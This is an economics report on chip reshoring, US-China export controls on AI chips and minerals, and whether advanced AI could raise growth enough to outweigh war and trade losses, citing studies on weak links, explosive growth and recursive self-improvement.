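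They then examined actual policies in 58 countries and 732 industries between 2009 and 2021. Three years after a government introduced one more direct support measure, such as a grant, the industry's output was about 0.5% higher and its productivity 0.3% higher. These effects are small compared with the industries' average output growth of 6.5% a year. They are also only associations, because governments may choose industries that would have grown anyway. The chapter does not include data on recent American industrial policy (Gulf Today, 2025), so it is not a direct test of the CHIPS Act.

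In a third model, a subsidy can help one industry and still harm the economy, because subsidised firms hire workers away from other industries, some of which may be more productive. Overall productivity in the model rises when rich countries spend 5.5% of GDP on subsidies aimed precisely at industries that become more efficient as they grow, but falls slightly when they spread the same amount evenly across all industries.

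The success of subsidies also depends on economic conditions. Aiyar and colleagues compare South Korea and Brazil, which both began large industrial programmes in the 1970s. South Korean firms had to compete and export to keep their support, and many kept growing faster for decades. Brazil relied on state companies and foreign loans. High inflation and a debt crisis undermined its programme. A country with costly credit and an unstable currency is therefore badly placed to build its own chip industry, even if it has the most to gain.

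Akimitsu is more optimistic about industrial policy. Private firms may refuse to build a plant that would be good for the country, because an established rival can cut prices until the newcomer fails. Governments can solve this by guaranteeing purchases or a minimum price. But Akimitsu's evidence that policy can reduce concentration comes from minerals, which many countries could refine with known methods, so it is much weaker evidence that a subsidy could create a second ASML or TSMC.

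Aiyar and colleagues measure benefits in output, productivity and prices, while Akimitsu is mainly concerned with losing supplies. A fab can therefore be a poor investment by the IMF's measures and still be worth having as insurance against shortages.

### Gas and helium during the war

The war in the Middle East also threatened chip makers' supplies of helium and electricity. Before the war, Qatar produced about a third of the world's helium, which fabs use to cool wafers, and shipped it through the Strait of Hormuz. Taiwan generated almost half its electricity from natural gas, and about a third of that gas came from Qatar. Taiwan required gas companies to hold only 11 days' supply.

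Neither shortage stopped the industry, and chip exports kept driving growth in Taiwan and South Korea. Both countries could still import gas from countries outside the Gulf, such as Australia and the United States. The United States also produces a lot of helium, and fabs can recycle some of the helium they use.

Akimitsu's formula helps explain why chip makers could cope with higher prices. If helium makes up 0.5% of a wafer's cost and its price triples, the wafer costs 1% more. If electricity makes up 5% and its price rises 40%, that adds another 2%. Chip makers can easily pay such increases during an AI boom, so they can outbid most other buyers. Poorer countries that import gas cannot easily pay more, so they bear some of the cost of keeping the fabs running.

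Taiwan's success in 2026 is poor evidence that it could withstand a blockade, which could keep out ships from every supplier, not just the group cut off by the closure of Hormuz. Taiwan has 11 days of gas in reserve, so it might have to ration electricity within weeks, and fabs could stop even if nobody attacked them.

### The effect on the price of AI computing

Reshoring raises the price of AI computing much less than it raises the price of a wafer. Suppose a $20,000 wafer yields 50 working processors, and an AI chip that sells for $35,000 contains two of them. Those two processors cost $800 to make. If American wafers cost 30% more, the AI chip costs another $240 to make, or 0.7% of its selling price.

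Moving the whole chain would cost more. If memory and packaging cost $6,000 per AI chip and also became 30% more expensive, the total increase would be about $2,040, or 6%. In the earlier example of a data centre, where chips account for 60% of spending, this would raise the user cost by about 5%, compared with 15% when the required return rose from 4% to 7%. Nvidia might absorb part of the increase, because it earns a large profit on each chip.

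A general tariff would be much more expensive, because importers would pay it on the value of the finished chip, including the designer's profit. A 25% tariff with no exemptions would raise the data centre's user cost by more than a fifth. Subsidies are therefore a cheaper way to protect AI investment, although taxpayers fund them.

In the simplest textbook model, a 5% higher user cost reduces the amount of AI equipment firms want by about 5%. This would be a small but lasting limit on AI's gains. Losing Taiwan's chip supply could stop most new AI chips for years, since a replacement fab takes about four years to build and start up. A complete supply chain outside Taiwan would therefore protect far more AI investment in a crisis than its higher costs would prevent in normal times. So far, American customers pay extra for chips from Arizona but remain exposed to almost all of the risk, because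 TSMC still has to package the AI chips in Taiwan.

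## What US and Chinese trade restrictions have done to AI

The United States and China restrict each other's access to chips, minerals and technology. As a result, Chinese companies have far less AI computing power than American ones, but their best models are only months behind. The economic damage therefore depends on whether a country gains more from having the best model or from having enough computing power to run a good one everywhere.

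### How the American controls work

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. Nvidia responded by designing slightly weaker chips for Chinese customers. A year later the department's Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) widened the rules, and the bureau tightened them again in December 2024. The controls also cover many goods that foreign companies make with American technology, so they can stop TSMC from making AI chips for Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer.

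The bureau ranks chips largely by a score:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of about 15,800 on the US export rules' measure of processing power. Until January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security normally refused licences to export chips of this class to China. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000, including the H200, which has the same processing power as the H100 but more memory. China may receive at most half as many of a given chip as American customers do, and an independent American laboratory must test samples before the chips are exported. The US government also charges a 25% tariff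 when the chips enter the United States from Taiwan on their way to China.

Chinese companies could still rent Nvidia chips in other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that has restricted this since 19 November 2026. Exporters need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million points of processing performance. That equals about 760 H100s, a tiny part of a large data centre. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned.

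The same rule removed a general control on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The Biden administration had introduced this control in January 2025, but the Trump administration never enforced it. The US government can still restrict a single company's models. In June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to get licences before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. It has since released newer models to the public.

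### What China restricts

China's main leverage is its control of minerals. Since April 2025 exporters have needed licences for certain rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. China announced much broader controls that October, then suspended them after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met. The suspension now lasts until 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). China has also suspended separate restrictions on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January 2027, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). Chip makers use gallium and germanium in some components.

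China produces almost all the world's gallium. On the concentration index in the previous section, gallium production scores about 9,800 out of 10,000, and rare-earth processing scores 8,100. Akimitsu points out that gallium is a by-product of aluminium ore, which many countries have. A long embargo would encourage them to build their own refineries, but buyers could run short of gallium for years before those refineries opened.

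In October 2026 China also proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, AI agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Under the draft, a Chinese company would need permission to install a restricted model on servers abroad, but foreigners could still use the model through a website or app. The draft exempts technology that is already public and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, companies have to register such exports in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

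### China's shortage of AI chips

The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. It measures each chip's processing power as a multiple of an Nvidia H100's.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power in H100 equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Trillions of operations per second per dollar, newest chips | 0.10 | 0.34 |
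| Memory speed per dollar, newest chips (gigabytes per second) | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The per-dollar figures are based on assumed prices of $20,000 for Huawei's chip and $40,000 for Nvidia's. For tasks that depend mainly on moving data, Huawei's chip may be equally good value. Nvidia's better software probably gives it a further advantage in practice.

Huawei's most urgent problem is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of the chips Huawei makes in 2026 depend on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled. With only Chinese memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own supply of usable memory in 2028, that share would reach only about 11%. Controls on chipmaking tools also prevent Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, from fitting as many transistors on a chip as TSMC can.

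Satellite images also show the gap in computing power. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They estimated its power capacity from the cooling equipment on the roofs and used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. They estimate that the site has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, or 7% of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2. The figure could be as low as 36,000 or as high as 141,000, or roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2.

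Huawei's chips also use more electricity, but this matters less than whether China can get enough chips. Four buildings at Horinger have a combined capacity of 286 megawatts, and three of them are in use. If the buildings are equally large, the site needs about 2.6 kilowatts for each H100 equivalent, roughly twice as much as a server with actual H100s. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity costs about $700 a year for each H100 equivalent, which is little compared with the price of an AI chip.

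Huawei's output understates China's total computing power, because other Chinese companies also make AI chips and many data centres still use Nvidia's. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count over 24 gigawatts of data centre capacity in China, more than two-fifths of the 56 gigawatts in the United States, but this includes ordinary data centres with few AI chips.

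### Smuggling, and chips that China turned away

Smuggling has eased the shortage by an unknown amount. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Even the median is more than the number of chips in use at Horinger. According to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), American authorities have since 2024 been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company that bought many Nvidia chips. The investigation is part of a wider inquiry into foreign companies suspected of passing chips on to China.

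China's government is now also restricting imports of American chips. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had not approved large imports. Together they have about two-thirds as much processing power as Huawei will produce in the whole year. Several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. China's government has therefore chosen to accept part of the country's chip shortage in order to become independent of American suppliers.

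DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, shows both the progress and the limits of this policy. Huawei's newest chips already handle substantial live traffic for one of DeepSeek's models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). DeepSeek also reportedly plans to install 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to Hart's *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (2026). That is half the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. These 160,000 chips would have the processing power of about 80,000 H100s, roughly the same as Horinger has now.

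### Why the models are closer than the chips

In *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, Parekh (2026) puts the American lead in AI models at three to six months and expects it to grow to nine. The gap is larger in some skills. In July 2026, British and American government testers had Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, attack a simulated company network. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models succeeded six or seven times. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary users would have seen a smaller difference.

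Chinese companies can come this close because training a good model takes only a small share of a country's chips. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is technically plausible. If the claim is true, the project used about 3% as many chips as Huawei makes in a year. Running AI for hundreds of millions of people and firms takes many more chips, so the shortage should limit how much Chinese models are used more than it limits their quality.

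Greater efficiency has also helped Chinese developers work under the controls. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, one of the weaker chips that Nvidia had designed for China. But developers everywhere have an incentive to save computing power, and the controls cannot explain most of the worldwide decline in the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, which fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

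Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and adapt them. Outside developers then improve the models at their own expense. Foreign users can also run them on their own Nvidia chips, so a shortage of chips in China does not stop its models from spreading abroad.

The most disputed contribution to China's progress is distillation, in which a company trains its model on a stronger model's outputs. In September 2026 American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an unnamed American official as saying that Washington considers distillation the main reason for China's progress. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.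 Distillation works best for catching up, because it needs a stronger model to learn from. If American companies block it, the gap between American and Chinese models should widen, and the amount it widens would help show how much distillation had contributed.

### Did the controls encourage China's open models?

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) argue in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that American restrictions made open models more attractive to Chinese developers. A company that fears losing access to foreign technology has good reason to prefer a model it can keep and modify.

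To test this, they counted how often developers copied projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, around four American policy events between August 2022 and December 2024. Copying of projects related to language models rose by 0.143 copies per project per week among developers they classed as Chinese and by 0.012 among those they classed as American, a gap of about one extra copy of each project every eight weeks. The gap was largest around the events that directly restricted chips.

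The classification is crude, because Jin and colleagues guessed the country from the time of day, counting everything in the first 18 hours as Chinese and the rest as American. GitHub's public records use universal time, so the Chinese group also includes most of the working day in India and Europe. The timing is another problem, because DeepSeek released V3 less than four weeks after the December 2024 controls, and a popular new Chinese model could have increased copying even without them.

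They also found that Chinese researchers published more papers on saving computing power after 2022, relative to Americans. However, they compared numbers of papers rather than shares, so the increase could reflect the rapid growth in China's output of AI papers overall.

There is better evidence on how widely people use Chinese open models. Researchers in both countries, including those at American companies, often mention them in papers, but American patents almost never do. Jin and colleagues suspect that companies use the models but avoid naming them in legal documents. That may be right, but patent applications usually stay secret for 18 months, so many that mention recent models have not been published yet.

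The study shows that Chinese open models spread widely while the United States tightened its controls, but it does not show that the controls caused the spread. China's government had promoted open collaboration since 2015, and companies that are behind often give products away to attract users. The controls probably strengthened a strategy that China already had.

### Lost sales and cheaper AI

The restrictions now cost Nvidia a small share of its revenue. It sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026, about 2% of its total revenue of $115.8 billion, and then stopped shipping them. The loss was proportionally larger in 2025, when a $4 billion drop in sales of the H20, another chip for the Chinese market, equalled about an eighth of Nvidia's quarterly revenue from data centre chips, based on figures in Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. While chips are scarce,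 Nvidia can sell to other customers much of what it can't sell to China, but losing the Chinese market would hurt it more if the AI boom ended.

American companies that use AI have gained from China's open models. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) describes a congressional report that names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users. These companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, good and easy to customise. The report calls this a security risk and proposes banning the models from federal contracts.

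Suppose an American company pays $10 million a year for an American model and could run a Chinese one on rented American servers for $3 million. If it switches, it saves $7 million, the American developer loses $10 million of revenue and the server owner gains $3 million. The Chinese developer may receive nothing. Such competition makes AI cheaper to adopt but makes it harder for American developers to earn back what they spend on computing power.

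### Countries caught in between

The American rules push other countries towards American-owned data centres. A Malaysian company now needs a licence to import advanced chips, while an American company building in Malaysia may not need one. Malaysia can still earn money from land, construction and electricity, but more of the profit from the computing goes abroad.

Huawei cannot fill the gap. It cannot meet demand for AI chips in China, so it has shelved plans to sell them abroad (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI, and the cost of training a leading model at least doubles each year, so most countries cannot replace American AI with their own.

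The order to Anthropic showed how suddenly they can lose access. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments negotiate guarantees and keep open models running on domestic servers as a backup. The backup models would protect most ordinary uses of AI, because a downloaded model keeps working whatever its maker's government decides, but they would not help users who need the newest models. China's proposed controls could also make future Chinese releases less dependable.

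### What separation might cost

Estimates of the cost differ mainly in how much trade and exchange of knowledge they assume would stop. *The Impact of Geopolitical Conflicts on Trade, Growth, and Innovation* (Góes and Bekkers, 2022) uses a trade model in which companies learn from the foreign suppliers whose goods they buy. In this model, splitting the world into a Western and an Eastern bloc would reduce welfare by as much as 12% in some regions. Poorer regions would lose the most because they would learn less from richer ones. In 2023, the IMF estimated losses of 8% to 12% of output in some countries if a split affected technology as well as trade.

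These figures are for a far deeper split than the one in 2026, since China and the United States still trade most goods. A narrower calculation fits the present restrictions better. According to Hart, China plans to invest $532 billion in computing over five years, or about $106 billion a year. If 60% goes on chips, and Nvidia's chips would provide 3.4 times as much processing power per dollar, China wastes about $45 billion a year, or roughly 0.2% of its GDP. For work that depends on memory speed, the waste could be close to zero.

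China also loses by getting better AI later. In the earlier example of a 10% gain from AI, a six-month delay would cost 5% of one year's GDP, and three more months would cost another 2.5%. The actual loss is probably smaller, because most firms take longer than these delays to adopt a new model. A lasting shortage of computing power would do more damage, because it could keep firms from using AI that already exists.

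None of these estimates includes the security benefits the controls are meant to bring, or the chance that a dispute over chips leads China to end its mineral truce.

### Protection or a spur to substitution

Supporters of the controls care more about AI than about chip sales. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* says the controls aim to limit the computing power China can use to build advanced AI. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than Chinese companies could produce until 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI's figures support this, since Huawei would need over three years to match that number at its present rate of production. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) says computing power will matter greatly for economic gains even if both countries have equally good models.

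Critics reply that the controls created a protected market for Huawei. Hart writes that Chinese buyers now avoid American chips even when they could get a licence. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips running popular models and beginning to train new ones. A Huawei executive's 2025 claim that Chinese chip makers had largely overcome the American restrictions was an exaggeration, given how few chips Huawei makes. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* also describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and Epoch expects developers to prefer Western chips when they can get them.

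The H200s stuck in Hong Kong weaken the argument that relaxing the controls would keep China dependent on American suppliers, because Beijing held the chips back even though the United States had offered to sell them. Critics can answer that Beijing might have trusted those suppliers without the 2022 controls. But China had already made technological self-reliance a national priority by then, so it would probably have supported Huawei anyway, though with less urgency and fewer willing customers.

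Much of the disagreement is about timing. If the most important advances in AI come before 2030, the controls restrict China when computing power matters most. If the gains build up over several decades, a few years of scarcity matter less, and American companies could face a stronger Chinese competitor for much longer.

### When rivalry speeds AI up

Rivalry can also increase AI investment, because governments that fear falling behind spend money that private investors might not. China's plan aims for 9,800 exaflops of AI computing power by 2030. If this counts 16-bit operations, as Chinese targets usually do, it equals the computing power of about ten million Nvidia H100 chips. Nvidia will produce more than twice that much computing power in 2026, but reaching the target would still be a large increase for China.

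China could spend more on chips and still have less computing power than it would have had with open trade. If rivalry doubles its spending, but each dollar buys only 30% as much processing power as it would from Nvidia, China ends up with 60% of the computing power it would otherwise have bought.

The world may still gain overall. TSMC cannot make enough AI chips for everyone, so the Nvidia chips that China does not buy go to customers elsewhere, and Huawei's chips add to the total. By Epoch AI's figures, this addition equals almost 4% of Nvidia's output in 2026. The true gain is smaller because some of Huawei's chips contain foreign parts that other companies could have used, and subsidies take money and engineers from other industries.

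Open Chinese models may be a more valuable result of the rivalry. They give firms in poorer countries capable AI without a licence fee, and they push American developers to cut prices. These benefits depend on Chinese companies continuing to publish their best models. They may stop once they take the lead, or if the Chinese government decides the models are too valuable to share.

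## When advanced AI would outweigh these limits

Most of the limits described so far would reduce an economy's output by a few per cent. AI that made the economy several times larger would outweigh them, even if it did nothing to end a war or lower a tariff. Whether such growth is realistic depends on how much of the world's work AI takes over and how quickly.

### How much AI would have to add

In the IMF's severe war scenario, world growth falls by 1.3 percentage points in the first year and by 1.0 points in the second. AI that adds 0.1 to 0.8 points a year, the IMF's medium-term range, would not offset this within those two years. At 0.8 points a year, making up the lost output would take almost three years, and at 0.1 points it would take 23 years. At 3 points a year, it would take about nine months.

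If the war also halved AI's contribution to growth, AI would have to add 2.6 percentage points a year in peacetime to cover the first year's loss. That is still far below explosive growth, which economists often define as 30% a year or more. AI could therefore outweigh a war or a recession without coming close to growth that fast.

### Weak links

Bottlenecks make it hard for AI to add even a few percentage points to annual growth. In the earlier example of code and approvals, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, unlimited code could at most double output. The same limit applies to a whole economy if AI can do half of all tasks in unlimited amounts and the other half stay as they are. Output would grow about 7% a year if it doubled over ten years, but only 2.3% a year if that took thirty. If AI can do nine-tenths of tasks in unlimited amounts, output can rise tenfold, which is 26% a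 year over ten years or 8% over thirty.

These limits depend on the assumption that people keep doing the same tasks as before. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) instead assume that workers and equipment can move to the tasks that AI cannot do. In their model, output rises fourfold when AI does half the tasks at no cost, and a hundredfold when it does nine-tenths of them. If displaced workers never find other work, the economy loses much of what AI could have added.

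The economist Charles Jones calls the remaining tasks weak links, because a chain is only as strong as its weakest one. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give a general formula for the gain when workers stay where they are:

output multiple = (1 ÷ (1 − share))^(elasticity ÷ (1 − elasticity))

The share is the part of the economy's costs that AI makes free. The table applies the formula to several shares.

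| What AI makes free | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All software (2% of costs) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Half of all paid work (a third of costs) | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Half of all costs | 1.3 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| Nine-tenths of all costs | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti use the second row for work that a person could do remotely on a computer. With an elasticity of 0.3, their preferred value, unlimited free work of this kind raises output by less than a fifth. If that gain is spread over ten years, it adds about 1.7 points a year to growth, which is enough to outweigh the severe war scenario. If it is spread over thirty years, it adds only about 0.6 points a year, which is too little to outweigh that scenario.

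The result depends heavily on the elasticity, which nobody has measured well for AI. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 for how easily machines replace workers in the United States. Across that range, the gain from free computer work runs from about 40% to fifteenfold. But substituting one whole task for another may be harder than substituting machines for workers, because a firm can buy a machine to do a worker's task but cannot skip the task.

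### What past automation suggests

Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, total factor productivity growth in private business up to 2023 would have been at least 87% lower. In their account, automation raises productivity mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve at least 3 percentage points a year faster.

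Much of this depends on a weak measurement. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated in each period, and they call this measurement "heroic". If automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT's answers indicated, the machines' minimum advantage in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

The paper then simulates two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the old trend. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. The gains in the second future would easily outweigh the losses in the IMF's war scenario. But growth in that simulation starts at 4.2%, and the United States is growing by only 2.3% in 2026, so machines across the economy are not yet improving that fast.

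Jones accepts that AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era. But he expects it to add only modestly to growth in the medium term, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that this is because growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

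*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of the disagreement to this point. Many AI researchers doubt that the bottlenecks will last. For example, Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040 in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expecting automation to come earlier than Jones does. The two sides could agree on the formula and still disagree about whether AI will do a third of the work by then or nearly all of it.

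### Models in which growth explodes

The weak-links argument no longer applies if AI can do every task. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in a 2017 paper that growth can explode if AI automates every task in producing goods and ideas. If a few essential tasks still need people, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), Trammell and Korinek find that automating all production, so that machines can build more machines, would raise growth dramatically even if people still did the research.

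Erdil and Besiroglu put a number on this condition. Once machines do all the work, output depends on technology and on the stock of machines:

output = technology × machines^β

The exponent β measures how much extra machines help. If it is 1, twice as many machines produce twice as much. A lower value means that something else, such as land or energy, runs short. Because richer economies can also pay for more research, growth accelerates even if β is somewhat below 1. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate, using a common estimate of how much harder new ideas are becoming to find, that β must exceed 0.68 for growth to accelerate, which means that doubling the machines must raise output by at least 60%. Growth would accelerate if inputs that nobody can increase account for a quarter of output, which makes β 0.75, but not if they account for 40%, which makes it 0.6.

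A simpler version of the argument needs no new technology. If an AI system can replace a worker, companies can add workers by buying chips. Growth exceeds 30% a year when

yearly cost of an AI worker < $150,000 × (share of income saved)^(10/7)

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the cost at $15,000, based on 2023 chip prices and a rough guess at how much computation the human brain does. At that cost, a country would have to save and invest about 20% of its income, which many already do.

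Macroeconomic limits such as tariffs can make this condition harder to meet. Chips make up about half of the $15,000 cost of an AI worker and electricity the rest, so a 25% tariff on chips would raise the cost only slightly, to about $16,900, and the necessary saving rate to 22%. The guess about how much computation it takes to match the brain matters far more. If it takes ten times as much, an AI worker would cost $150,000 and the country would have to save its entire income.

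Chip supply also limits how fast such a workforce could grow. If the same guess about the brain is right, an Nvidia H100 chip in use 40% of the time does about 80% as much computation as a person. The chips Nvidia makes in 2026 could run about 18 million AI workers. Working day and night, they might fill 75 million full-time jobs, or roughly 2% of the world's total. Better software could raise this number greatly, but if AI needed as much computation as the brain, matching the human workforce would take many years of chip production.

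In Epoch AI's *GATE* model (2025), investment buys computing power, the computing power automates tasks, and the added output funds more investment. Growth accelerates if each round of automation funds enough computing power to automate the next tasks quickly. The model includes some physical limits and assumes that rapid construction costs more.

However, *GATE* assumes that a single planner makes all investment decisions to maximise everyone's consumption. The planner cannot go bankrupt, and lenders never panic. The standard version also assumes the planner knows how much computing power full automation needs, though users can add uncertainty, which might reduce investment. The model is therefore useful for studying what the technology allows, but it leaves out many of the financial obstacles that matter most when macroeconomic conditions are weak.

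### AI that improves AI

Growth might also accelerate because AI helps to develop better AI. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), research in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these effects together outweigh the tendency of ideas to become harder to find. In a simple simulation, AI that does all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors leads to unlimited growth within six years.

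Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates about a 50% chance that better software alone would keep AI progress accelerating, compared with 65% for better chip designs and 80% for producing more chips. But producing more chips requires new factories, which take about four years to build and depend on foreign machines and a great deal of capital. Software can improve in existing data centres, so it offers AI the best chance of overcoming macroeconomic and geopolitical limits quickly.

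Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, test whether this is already happening. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and calculate

strength of the loop = return to research × research gain per index point × index points from better algorithms

If the result is above 1, AI progress accelerates even without more researchers or chips. The calculation assumes a return to research of 1, because the efficiency of AI algorithms and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year. Making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient raises the index by about 6.5 points, so for progress to accelerate, each extra point has to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

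So far, productivity has risen by about 9% per point. Engineers at Anthropic reported in 2026 that its Claude models made them about four times as productive, after the models had gained 16 points in just over a year. At that rate, the strength of the loop is about 0.6, which is too weak for it to sustain itself.

This result could easily change with better data. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is an overestimate, and a twofold gain would reduce the strength to about 0.3. But they cite another estimate that algorithms improve tenfold each year instead of threefold, which, with the fourfold gain, would raise the strength to about 1.2, above the threshold. They also think the gain per point has been growing.

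*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticises standard models for assuming that enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. In such models, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper's own model separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how efficiently it does them. If AI cannot choose good experiments, for example, running more copies does not fix this.

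Researchers also need chips for their experiments and data for training, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that a shortage of either could slow software progress. Cunningham and colleagues describe evidence that many past improvements in algorithms worked best in very large models. If that remains true, better software will need more computing power to be useful, so an export ban or costly credit that limits computing power will also slow software progress.

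### Older objections and later evidence

In 2021 the economist William Nordhaus published a set of tests for whether computers were about to cause explosive economic growth. If they were, productivity growth should have been speeding up and capital's share of income should have been rising rapidly. Nordhaus concluded that explosive growth was not near.

Those tests used data from before generative AI. Jones and Tonetti's figures show that capital's share of income in American private business rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023. Nordhaus was looking for such a rise, but AI caused little of it. Such tests can also miss an approaching explosion in growth. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations where AI continues the historical pattern, growth looks the same for 75 years whether it later explodes or slows down.

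Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year over the next decade. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises his reasoning that firms can profitably automate only a limited share of tasks, and that the evidence of savings comes mostly from tasks that are easy for AI. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied that other reasonable assumptions gave about 0.7 points a year. AI has become much more capable since then, so Acemoglu's estimate is now most useful as a forecast of what the AI of 2024 could do. But even 0.7 points a year would not offset the losses in the severe war scenario.

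### How much work AI does now

Under the weak-links formula, AI could outweigh the severe war scenario if it made all the work people do on computers almost free within about ten years. For larger or longer-lasting gains, it would have to take over physical tasks too. AI has made the most progress in AI research itself. According to Cunningham and colleagues, engineers at Anthropic merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

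Elsewhere the effects are much smaller. In a 2026 survey of over 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine-tenths said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years. The output gain amounts to less than 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year. The executives may be underestimating AI, but if they are roughly right, its gains will not outweigh the losses in even the IMF's milder war scenario before 2029.

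The contrast between the laboratories and other firms may last. AI learns fastest when a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think AI progress could accelerate in these narrow fields while the rest of the economy changes slowly. A laboratory might improve its algorithms every week without making a hospital or a building site much more productive.

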